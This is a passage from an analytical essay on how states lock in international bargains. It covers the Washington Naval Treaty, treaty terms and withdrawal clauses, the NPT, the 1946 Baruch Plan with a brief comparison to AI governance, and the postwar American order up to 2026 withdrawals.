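The minimum term may also have kept Japan in the treaty longer. The League of Nations Covenant let members leave at any time on two years' notice, and Japan used that right soon after the League condemned its conduct in Manchuria. Giving notice under the naval treaty in 1933 would not have released Japan before the minimum term ended. Japan started no new battleship for more than five years after the invasion. It may have stayed partly because the limits still suited it while the United States was building so little, but a right to leave at any time would have made it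 easier to leave sooner.

Notice also gave the other powers time to respond. Seven years passed between Japan's notice and the *Yamato*'s entry into service in December 1941. Two of those years were the notice period, and designing and building the ship took most of the rest. A two-year notice period would offer much less protection against a weapon that a country could build in months.

The treaty had protected Britain against the American navy, the rival it worried about in 1922. By 1936 Britain had little reason to fear that navy. It feared Japan and Germany, and the long pause in shipbuilding had left it with old ships and fewer yards and armour plants for building new ones. The United States had left Guam and the Philippines poorly defended. It could resume shipbuilding in 1937, but it could not make up fifteen years of missed work on bases.

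### Fixed terms and renegotiation

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos gives a general account of why governments limit how long a treaty lasts. Governments often sign without knowing how the gains will be divided. In her model, they learn this from experience and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful when outside events make it hard to tell which results came from the treaty, and the 1930s had many such events, including a depression and a war in China.

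A later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), finds that treaties are more likely to have a finite term when uncertainty is high and states are risk-averse, and less likely when such terms have large drawbacks. About two-thirds of the 146 treaties in its random sample had a finite term. The share ranged from nearly 80 per cent for economic agreements to 44 per cent for human rights agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016), the opening chapter of a book based on 234 treaties, goes further, arguing that under high uncertainty states will often refuse to cooperate without a finite term.

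A state that expects to decline may have a fair idea of who will gain from renegotiation, because it will be weaker at each new round. In the earlier example, the two economies start at 100 and 50. When a ten-year treaty expires, they are at about 122 and 90, and the leader can still bargain from the stronger position. When a second ten-year term ends, they are at 149 and 160. The declining state would want either a first term that ends while it still leads, followed by a very long second one, or a long term from the start. The rising state would prefer to renegotiate soon after it overtakes the other.

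A right to leave can therefore help persuade a rising state to sign. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer 2010) treats withdrawal clauses and expiry dates as concessions that other states can offer to a rising one. The Washington treaty's fifteen-year term looks like a compromise of this kind. It was also unusually long. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* cites Koremenos's finding that about half of security treaties have a limited term, and that the average term is five years. Negotiators can also schedule a revision without letting the whole treaty lapse, as the founders of the satellite body Intelsat did in 1964.

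### Leaving with a clause and without one

An expiry date releases every state at once, while a withdrawal clause lets one state leave and usually keeps the treaty in force for the rest. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) reports that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two states, and found withdrawal clauses in 60 per cent. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The difference makes sense if a sudden departure does more harm in security than in human rights, where a state's obligations are mainly to its own people.

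Notice periods also vary, with six and twelve months the most common. Finke calculates that a four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Nau's data, so over a quarter of those treaties allow exit at least that quickly. Some treaties preserve certain benefits after they end. Investment treaties, for example, often protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) links the length of such commitments to uncertainty at home as well as to doubts about the other party's promises. Benefits that survive withdrawal could suit a declining state, provided somebody can still enforce them.

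Arms control treaties often require a departing state to give a public reason. A typical clause allows withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have put the state's "supreme interests" at risk. The state normally judges for itself whether this has happened, so the other parties cannot veto its withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause of this type.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules for treaties that have no withdrawal clause. Article 54 allows a state to leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for ending or leaving it only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give twelve months' notice. The drafters disagreed about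 which treaties carry an implied right. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for them, thought that trade treaties and alliances did and that disarmament treaties did not. Helfer calls the final wording an uneasy compromise.

Keeping a treaty in force by default can have some effect. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. UN officials refused to accept this, and North Korea later sent the overdue report that the treaty required. But filing a report takes a government little effort, and a state that had decided to rearm would have far more reason to ignore a legal objection.

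Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. An expected shift in power would seem to fail the first condition. If two governments sign because both expect one to overtake the other, neither can easily claim surprise. That favours the declining state on paper, though *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the rule is valid or usable in practice.

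States rarely withdraw under any of these rules. Among 5,416 multilateral treaties, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 of the treaties.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) began with a fixed term and later became permanent. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

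The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no time limit. As Onderco recounts, America's European allies pressed for one because they feared for their security and their nuclear industries. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that history might burst. Italy proposed renewable terms with an easy exit at the end of each, and Germany wanted five to ten years. The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit, and the parties settled on 25 years, after which a majority of members would extend the treaty either permanently or for one or more further fixed periods. As at Washington in 1922, the states that the terms favoured wanted them to last, while states that might later want more asked for a limit.

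By 1995 the European allies had stopped objecting. The United States had given them conventional military aid and security guarantees, and many Europeans had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. Most of the remaining opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, whose members thought the five nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Critics suggested rolling extensions, which would have preserved some leverage over them.

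The conference made the treaty permanent instead. The non-nuclear states already had access to civilian nuclear technology, inspections of one another and a pledge by the five to negotiate disarmament. In 1995 they also obtained stronger five-yearly reviews, disarmament principles with a 1996 target for a nuclear test ban, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The non-nuclear states had made a permanent concession immediately in return for promises about later conduct, which is the reverse of front-loading. When those promises went unmet, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

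They can still withhold agreement at the reviews, where a final document needs every delegation's consent. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one, a first for the treaty. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, identifies a dispute between the United States and Iran as the immediate cause. The United States insisted on a passage about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran, which American and Israeli forces had attacked that year, refused to let the text single it out. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February.

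SWP nevertheless considers the NPT resilient. A non-nuclear state gives up the bomb mainly so that its neighbours will do the same, and that exchange does not depend on whether the five recognised nuclear powers disarm. More than 20 states have considered nuclear weapons since 1970, but of these only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today, and India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. SWP sees a greater danger in Russia and China using nuclear threats to expand their influence while the American lead narrows and the United States becomes less willing to protect its allies. The treaty became permanent in 1995, but many of those allies accepted it because of guarantees that still depend on American power.

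Some governments and lawyers are now considering withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In July 2026 Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argued that Germany could lawfully leave in certain circumstances, or use that freedom to bargain for firmer security guarantees. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covered a similar debate in Tehran in November. Ten days later the Russian agency RIA Novosti, in *Iran Has Prepared Several Bills on Leaving the NPT, Says Deputy* (2026), reported that the drafts were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and many members still do not recognize that withdrawal. The NPT requires three months' notice, compared with the two years Japan had to give in 1934 to leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

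## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946, the United States proposed a much stricter system than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature more than twenty years later. It was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled the materials needed to build them. American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last, but few thought it would be permanent. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

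### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee turned to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the former head of a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote most of their plan. It came out in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) and is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it as the most detailed American proposal of the period.

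The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors could not police a ban on atomic weapons while governments ran their own nuclear plants. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and operate every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments could run power stations and research reactors under licence. Only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so anyone else caught doing it would clearly be breaking the rules.

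The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would start far ahead if the system collapsed. A government that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions and give the others time to arm. The report contained little about punishment. Los Alamos National Laboratory compares the plan's reliance on openness and cooperation to that of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement against using chemical weapons.

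The plan relied partly on the hope that nuclear fuel could be "denatured", or mixed so that it would run a reactor but not explode. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical. Without denaturing, it was much harder to separate the safe work that nations could do themselves from the dangerous work reserved for an international body.

In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive) openly acknowledged that international control would end the American monopoly sooner. But it said the monopoly "could not be permanent" in any case, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Sharing theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all.

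The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left the order of the steps to negotiators, on the grounds that it would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. The report also reassured American readers that the existing plants and stockpiles would stay in the United States during the transition, so the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down midway. Soviet readers could also see that a breakdown would leave the United States with the advantage.

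### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan, leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry and adding penalties for violations.

In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block sanctions, including those against itself. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months.

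He also made the order of events more definite. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process partway and lose very little.

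### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, says he wanted governments to ban atomic weapons first and consider enforcement afterwards. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported the deadlines.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys raw materials and takes over dangerous plants | All parties ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
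| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Controls | Before disarmament | After the ban |
| Punishment | Immediate, with no veto | National penalties, which each state enacts within six months; veto kept |

Gromyko later said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported at the end of July that he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

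His fullest account of the Soviet objections is in the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He told the Council that the American plan sought a monopoly that everyone agreed could not last. He said the plan put off the ban indefinitely by requiring a broad system of controls first, while the United States went on making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. He also objected that removing the veto would mean assuming from the outset that the great powers were the likely violators.

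The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because the United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. If the Soviet Union accepted Baruch's terms, it would give up its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons for an unknown number of years. Even after giving up its last bomb, the United States would still have people who knew how to build more.

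Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made much the same criticism. He said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. In his view, the United States was asking the Soviets to disclose this information before it decided whether to proceed.

Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which American war planners badly wanted to know. This complicates the earlier argument that an honest rising state should welcome inspection, because a rival can use the same reports that reassure it to pick targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

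### Why neither order was believable

To illustrate the commitment problem, suppose each government values being the only one with the bomb at 7, a working control system at 5, an arms race at 3, and being the only one without the bomb at 1. Both would rather have controls than a race.

Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union first opens its territory and halts its programme. The United States can then carry out its side of the bargain and get 5, or refuse and get 7. The Soviet Union expects a refusal, which would leave it with 1, so it prefers the race. Under Gromyko's order, the United States first destroys its bombs. The Soviet Union can then admit inspectors and get 5, or build in secret and get 7 if it succeeds before the Americans rearm. The United States therefore also prefers the race.

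A government that feared a race more might value a monopoly at only 4 and keep its word. But its rival could not see those values and would have to risk trusting it.

With the original numbers, a penalty worth more than 2 would make either order work. Baruch's punishment clause tried to provide one, but the only penalty heavy enough to deter a great power was war. For this reason, Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto was a distraction. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse, and the other states could act without the Council's permission. The threat was also one-sided, because only the United States would have atomic bombs until the final stage, so nobody could have punished it for failing to complete the plan.

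Smaller, matched steps would have reduced what either side could gain by stopping partway. They were hard to design because the two sides had such different things to give up. The United States could restart a bomb factory after shutting it, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its uranium deposits secret again after revealing them.

### How long the monopoly would last

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, advised in September 1944 that the United States would keep its atomic lead for no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. From November 1945 onwards, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, usually said twenty years. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after the United States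 did.

Groves based his figure on his view that Soviet industry was backward and on his effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust buying it controlled 97 per cent of world output. He believed the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not exploit it quickly. He kept the buying programme secret, so he could dismiss critics as uninformed. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

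Americans' forecasts of how long their atomic lead would last shaped what they were willing to offer. Bush, who expected a short lead, proposed in November 1945 a series of exchanges that would end with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Baruch and his associates thought that without a deal their country would still dominate atomic weapons for decades, so they had little reason to improve their terms. A leading state that overestimates how well it would do without a deal will offer too little while it still has something to trade.

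The same overconfidence may have made a preventive war less likely. Several American generals favoured using force against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to at least threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give other reasons why Truman did not attack. The public was tired of war, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and American planners did not know where to aim.

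The United States also had very few bombs. A January 1946 plan called for 196, but the country had about seven at the end of that year and 13 at the end of 1947. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The Americans had been negotiating over a stockpile whose size even their president did not know, and declaring its true size would have weakened their bargaining position.

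### The vote, and why the talks failed

At the end of December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further. Talks continued until November 1949, though according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the negotiators had admitted a stalemate in May 1948.

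The dispute over the order of steps is one explanation for the plan's failure, and both governments treated it as important. They came closer on other points. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By February 1947 Gromyko accepted that such a body could decide ordinary business by majority vote and that the veto would apply to sanctions, but he still wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first. The order of steps may have been the main obstacle left, or the Soviet concessions may have been for show. Skobel'tsyn had warned in October that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center cautions that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

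Distrust was also growing. The two governments quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and news of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. Truman had lost interest in a deal by the middle of the year. Better relations would have helped, but probably not enough, since even Britain, a close ally of the United States, built its own bomb.

The sincerity of both sides is doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe believe the Acheson–Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal, but they report that historians see Baruch as weakly committed at best. In their account, Washington was negotiating for propaganda by mid-1946. Historians also see propaganda in Gromyko's draft, which set a three-month deadline that the United States was never going to accept.

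The strongest evidence concerns Stalin, who began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Baruch's terms therefore cannot have caused it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that is right, Stalin's refusal was partly a response to the commitment problem. Stalin could also have begun the programme as insurance, and a better offer might have persuaded him to drop it. That seems unlikely given his hostility to foreign inspectors, though historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

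Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They doubt that better-informed or better-organized policymaking would have saved it. The plan might have had a chance if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been roughly equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

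### The comparison with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons it might hold for later technologies, including AI. They find it remarkable that influential people in a state with a nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Fear of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the atomic scientists had made a radical scheme respectable. Support from more pragmatic officials was useful but quickly faded. Zaidi and Dafoe advise reformers to build broad coalitions and include technical experts who understand politics. They also warn against letting secrecy give one official the kind of power Groves had.

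AI is harder to control than atomic energy in some ways. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, but private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it, so a country that accepted strict limits would give up income as well as military strength. Nuclear tests and uranium supplies are easier to monitor than AI development. By 1946 the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the dangers of AI may not be as visible before governments have to act. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed.

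The UN dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the plan's lessons for superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

However, partial controls may be less reassuring for AI. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can tolerate a rival with a larger arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious similar plateau in the strategic value of AI. A government that gave up its lead could not count on reaching a point where falling further behind would stop mattering.

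## The American order built after 1945

While the talks on atomic energy were failing, the United States had far more success with other institutions. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations and the NATO alliance, and signed a security treaty with Japan. No state had come out of a great war so dominant, but the American lead was likely to shrink as Europe and Japan rebuilt. Ikenberry argues that American leaders used the moment to strike a bargain in which the United States accepted some limits on its power, and weaker states accepted rules that suited it then and might still suit it later.

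If he is right, a state should bind itself while it is strongest, long before anyone thinks it is declining. The United States, which struck the bargain, began to abandon parts of it in 2025 and 2026, which is awkward for that advice.

### The victor's bargain

A major war gives its winner what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. The winner can dominate other states, withdraw, or give up some immediate gains to build an order that the others will accept. The third option makes most sense if the winner expects its power advantage to shrink.

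Suppose the winner and the weaker states divide benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. The winner could bargain hard and take 8 in the first period, but it would get only 3 in the second, after the others have recovered. Stable rules would make trade and defence easier to plan and raise the total to 11 per period. If the rules give the winner 6 and the others 5 each period, the winner gets 12 over the two periods instead of 11, and the others get 10 instead of 9.

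Both sides gain from the bargain, but each has a reason to break it. The winner could take 8 in the first period rather than 6, and the others could take 7 in the second rather than 5. The bargain therefore needs some way to hold each side to its terms while that side is stronger.

Weaker states worry first that the winner will dominate them or abandon them when they need its help. The winner can reassure them through strategic restraint, which means limiting its own use of power to win lasting consent. It can join alliances that commit it to defend others and accept rules that apply to itself. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution. Under a constitution, the losers of an election accept the result because the winners' power is limited and because there will be another election.

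In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that a strong state can often create an institution without weaker states, which then join because being left out would be worse. He doubted that they joined because they felt reassured. For example, a government might rate a world without the institution at 5, membership at 4 and staying outside at 2. Once the institution is certain to go ahead, the government will join, even though it would prefer that the institution did not exist. In Gruber's account, Mexico sought a North American trade agreement largely because an earlier deal between Canada and the United States threatened to draw trade and investment away from it.

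The two accounts differ most over what happens when the leader weakens. States that joined because the rules reassured them, as Ikenberry argues, have a reason to stay, but states that joined to avoid exclusion, as Gruber argues, will want new terms or a way out as soon as the leader can no longer go ahead without them. Few states have left the main postwar institutions, which supports Ikenberry's account. But several rising states have demanded more influence in them, and China has backed alternatives such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which fits Gruber's.

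Another objection is that the strongest state never really accepted limits on its power. *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller, 2001) praised Ikenberry's account of how victors treat defeated powers but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) effectively limit a hegemon. Ikenberry grants that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible.

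The record gives Schweller some support. President Clinton led NATO into the Kosovo war in 1999 without putting the matter to the UN Security Council, and President George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's authorization. Yet Romero and Patrick (2026) point out in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* that both presidents offered legal justifications and that Clinton worked through allies. The institutions made it harder for the United States to act alone, but they did not prevent it. This helps weaker states somewhat, but only while the leading state cares what others think of it.

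Ikenberry argues that democracy did much to make American promises believable. Foreign governments could watch policy take shape in Washington and argue their case there, so they had less reason to fear a sudden reversal. He also thinks that binding agreements between democracies are harder to undo. But an election can still undo them, and allies who see the reversal coming may be unable to stop it. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, rejoining in between. It began leaving the World Health Organization (WHO) in Donald Trump's first term, reversed the decision under Joe Biden and left in January 2026.

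### Cheaper to keep than to create

The bargain also has to last into the second period, when the weaker states have recovered and could demand 7 instead of 5. Ikenberry argues that institutions become more valuable with use, because governments build new agreements on top of old ones and companies invest on the assumption that the rules will last. By the time the other states are strong enough to scrap the rules, they may lose more by doing so than the 2 they would gain.

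Robert Keohane had made a related argument in *After Hegemony* (1984), when many scholars thought that American decline would wreck economic cooperation. He studied regimes, meaning the rules and procedures that states follow on a particular subject such as trade or money. Regimes help states see who is keeping their word. They also make bargaining easier, because governments do not have to settle who will meet, what they will discuss and how they will decide each time a problem comes up. Keohane concluded that states may need a hegemon to create a regime but can often maintain it without one.

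Suppose an organization costs 30 to set up and 2 a year to run, and brings its members benefits worth 4 a year. Recovering the founding cost would take fifteen years, so a group of middle powers might never set it up. If a hegemon pays that cost, the members afterwards need only compare the benefits with the running cost. They will keep the organization even if its benefits fall to 3 a year, although nobody would found it at that level.

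The 1970s gave this argument some support. Western Europe and Japan had considerably narrowed the economic gap with the United States, which stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 and so brought down the system of fixed exchange rates. But the IMF survived and took on other work, oil-importing states founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, and governments completed another round of tariff cuts in 1979. However, the states involved were mostly American allies with similar political systems. Power has since shifted mainly towards China, which has less in common with the United States than Japan or West Germany did.

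Keohane's argument explains why an institution might outlast the hegemon that built it, but not why the hegemon would keep its share of the benefits. In the first example, the recovering states could keep the rules and the total of 11 but insist on taking 7. A regime that makes bargaining easier also makes it easier to renegotiate these shares. To keep its 6, the declining state needs terms that are hard to change as well as an organization that is hard to replace.

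### Three settlements

Ikenberry tests his theory on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. In each, the leading state tried to use institutions to bind the great powers together. He expects this to work best when the leading state is much more powerful than the others and the states involved are democracies. A large power gap gives the leading state more to offer in a bargain and makes the other states more eager for formal commitments from it.

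In 1815 Britain led the powers that had defeated Napoleon. They considered a general guarantee of each other's security, but it failed, mainly because these governments could not make binding commitments. Russian policy, for example, depended on Tsar Alexander's personal and rather eccentric views. But the powers began to consult each other regularly, which Ikenberry counts as a trace of the kind of order he describes.

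By 1919 the leading victors were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson had an ambitious plan for a League of Nations. European leaders worried about American domination and abandonment, and tried to get a security commitment from the United States. The allies' interests already conflicted, but Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach. He blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities.

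After 1945 the conditions for building international institutions were much better. The United States had a far bigger lead in power than it had in 1919, or than Britain had in 1815, and European governments were eager for commitments. The institutions they built lasted for decades.

There are only three cases, and only one is a clear success. The victors achieved less in 1919 than the theory suggested they would, and blaming one man's stubbornness for the shortfall makes it harder to say what would count against the theory. The choices of a few leaders might explain the success of 1945 just as well.

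The Soviet threat is the other obvious explanation for why states accepted the American order. Frightened governments in Western Europe would have wanted an alliance with the United States even if it had barely restrained itself. This explanation fits NATO (1949) and the treaty with Japan (1951) better than it fits the IMF and the World Bank. Delegates agreed on the plans for those two in July 1944, at a conference that the Soviet Union attended as an ally.

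Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to measure, so he emphasizes what happened afterwards. Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected NATO to decay and Germany and Japan to start balancing against the United States once the common enemy had gone. Neither had happened when he wrote, about a decade later. This is good evidence that the order did not rest on fear of the Soviet Union alone. But the Soviet collapse increased American relative power. The 1990s therefore tested whether weaker states would put up with an even stronger leader, but not whether the rules would last once the United States lost its advantage.

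The Soviet Union is in some ways the more relevant case, because it was the state in decline. Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If so, these institutions helped a declining state accept a loss peacefully even though it did not belong to them. But they gave the Soviet Union no vote or veto, and NATO later admitted former Soviet allies in Eastern Europe, so a government in the same position today might be more cautious about relying on institutions it does not belong to.

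### How often institutions die

Historians tend to study the famous institutions, which are mostly the ones that lasted. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni instead traced more than 500 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2015, and found that over a third no longer existed by the end of the period. Keeping an organization may be easier than creating one, but governments quite often decide that even keeping it is not worthwhile.

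An organization can also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray studied international economic organizations and found that about 52 per cent were functioning and 10 per cent were effectively dead. The other 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. A declining state gains little from a zombie, because the rules it wanted to preserve have little effect. Gray found that organizations were more likely to keep functioning if they could attract good staff and had some freedom to make policy.

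Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra reached a similar result with a different method in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021). They studied 150 international organizations between 1815 and 2014 and found that only the size of the secretariat, the permanent staff, clearly predicted which ones would survive. Clauses that let members adapt or escape their obligations made no measurable difference. This surprised Debre and Dijkstra, because governments write such clauses to help treaties survive shocks. Changes in the international balance of power did not explain which organizations died either. The link between staff size and survival may exist partly because governments spend more on organizations they already intend to keep.

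States withdraw from international institutions less often than the number of institutional deaths might suggest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted only three or four withdrawals a year, while states today together hold many thousands of memberships. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that a decade of nationalist and populist politics has had no discernible effect on withdrawals, and that the WTO is still gaining members. But he calls this stability superficial. A government can remain a member while it stops paying its contributions or blocks decisions.

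### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reassessed his book after nearly two decades, in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration. He described that administration's conduct as a "radical assault" on the postwar order. His theory had explained why weaker states would not overturn the order, but it explained less about why the state that built the order would attack it.

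Trump's second administration went further, and began leaving the WHO and the Paris agreement on its first day. During 2025 it also stopped taking part in the UN Human Rights Council, froze its funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees and announced that it would leave UNESCO again. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered government departments to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN entities and 35 other bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) justified the order on grounds of American interests, security, prosperity and sovereignty.

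The order published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) is narrower than its title suggests. For UN entities, withdrawal means ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Many of the 31 UN entities listed are not bodies that a state can resign from. They include the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, the UN staff college and the International Law Commission, a panel of legal experts. The United States still belongs to the UN, which runs them. The list also includes the 1992 climate convention, which is the treaty underlying the Paris agreement and which a state can leave.

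Most of the 66 bodies were small. Romero and Patrick give the examples of the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories. They count the climate convention, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, its trade and development conference, UN Women and the Peacebuilding Commission among the most important losses. According to the French research institute IDDRI, the withdrawals announced between January 2025 and January 2026 account for only 4 per cent of what the United States gave international organizations in 2023.

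The United States' unpaid bills did more damage. Romero and Patrick report that by spring 2026 it owed about $4 billion to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. It accounted for over 95 per cent of the overdue payments to the regular budget. The United States and China together provide 42 per cent of that budget, according to *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (GZERO Media, 2026). The UN cut its regular budget by 15 per cent and eliminated nearly 3,000 headquarters posts, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that it could run out of money by July. Washington paid about $160 million in February and demanded further reforms before it would release more. In August the administration told Congress that it planned to pay $725 million, according to a notice seen by Reuters and described in *U.S. Keeps UN Afloat With $725 Million Payment* (Dragu, 2026).

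The WHO, which lost its largest donor, planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. If Debre and Dijkstra are right, such cuts remove the one thing that clearly helps international organizations survive.

The United States had used money as leverage before. American laws of 1985 and 1999 tied UN dues to budget discipline and a different division of costs, and Romero and Patrick think both produced settlements largely to Washington's liking. They see a clearer break in the use of force. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026 without Security Council authorization, and they think the administration shows disdain for any legal limit on American power, which earlier presidents had at least avoided doing.

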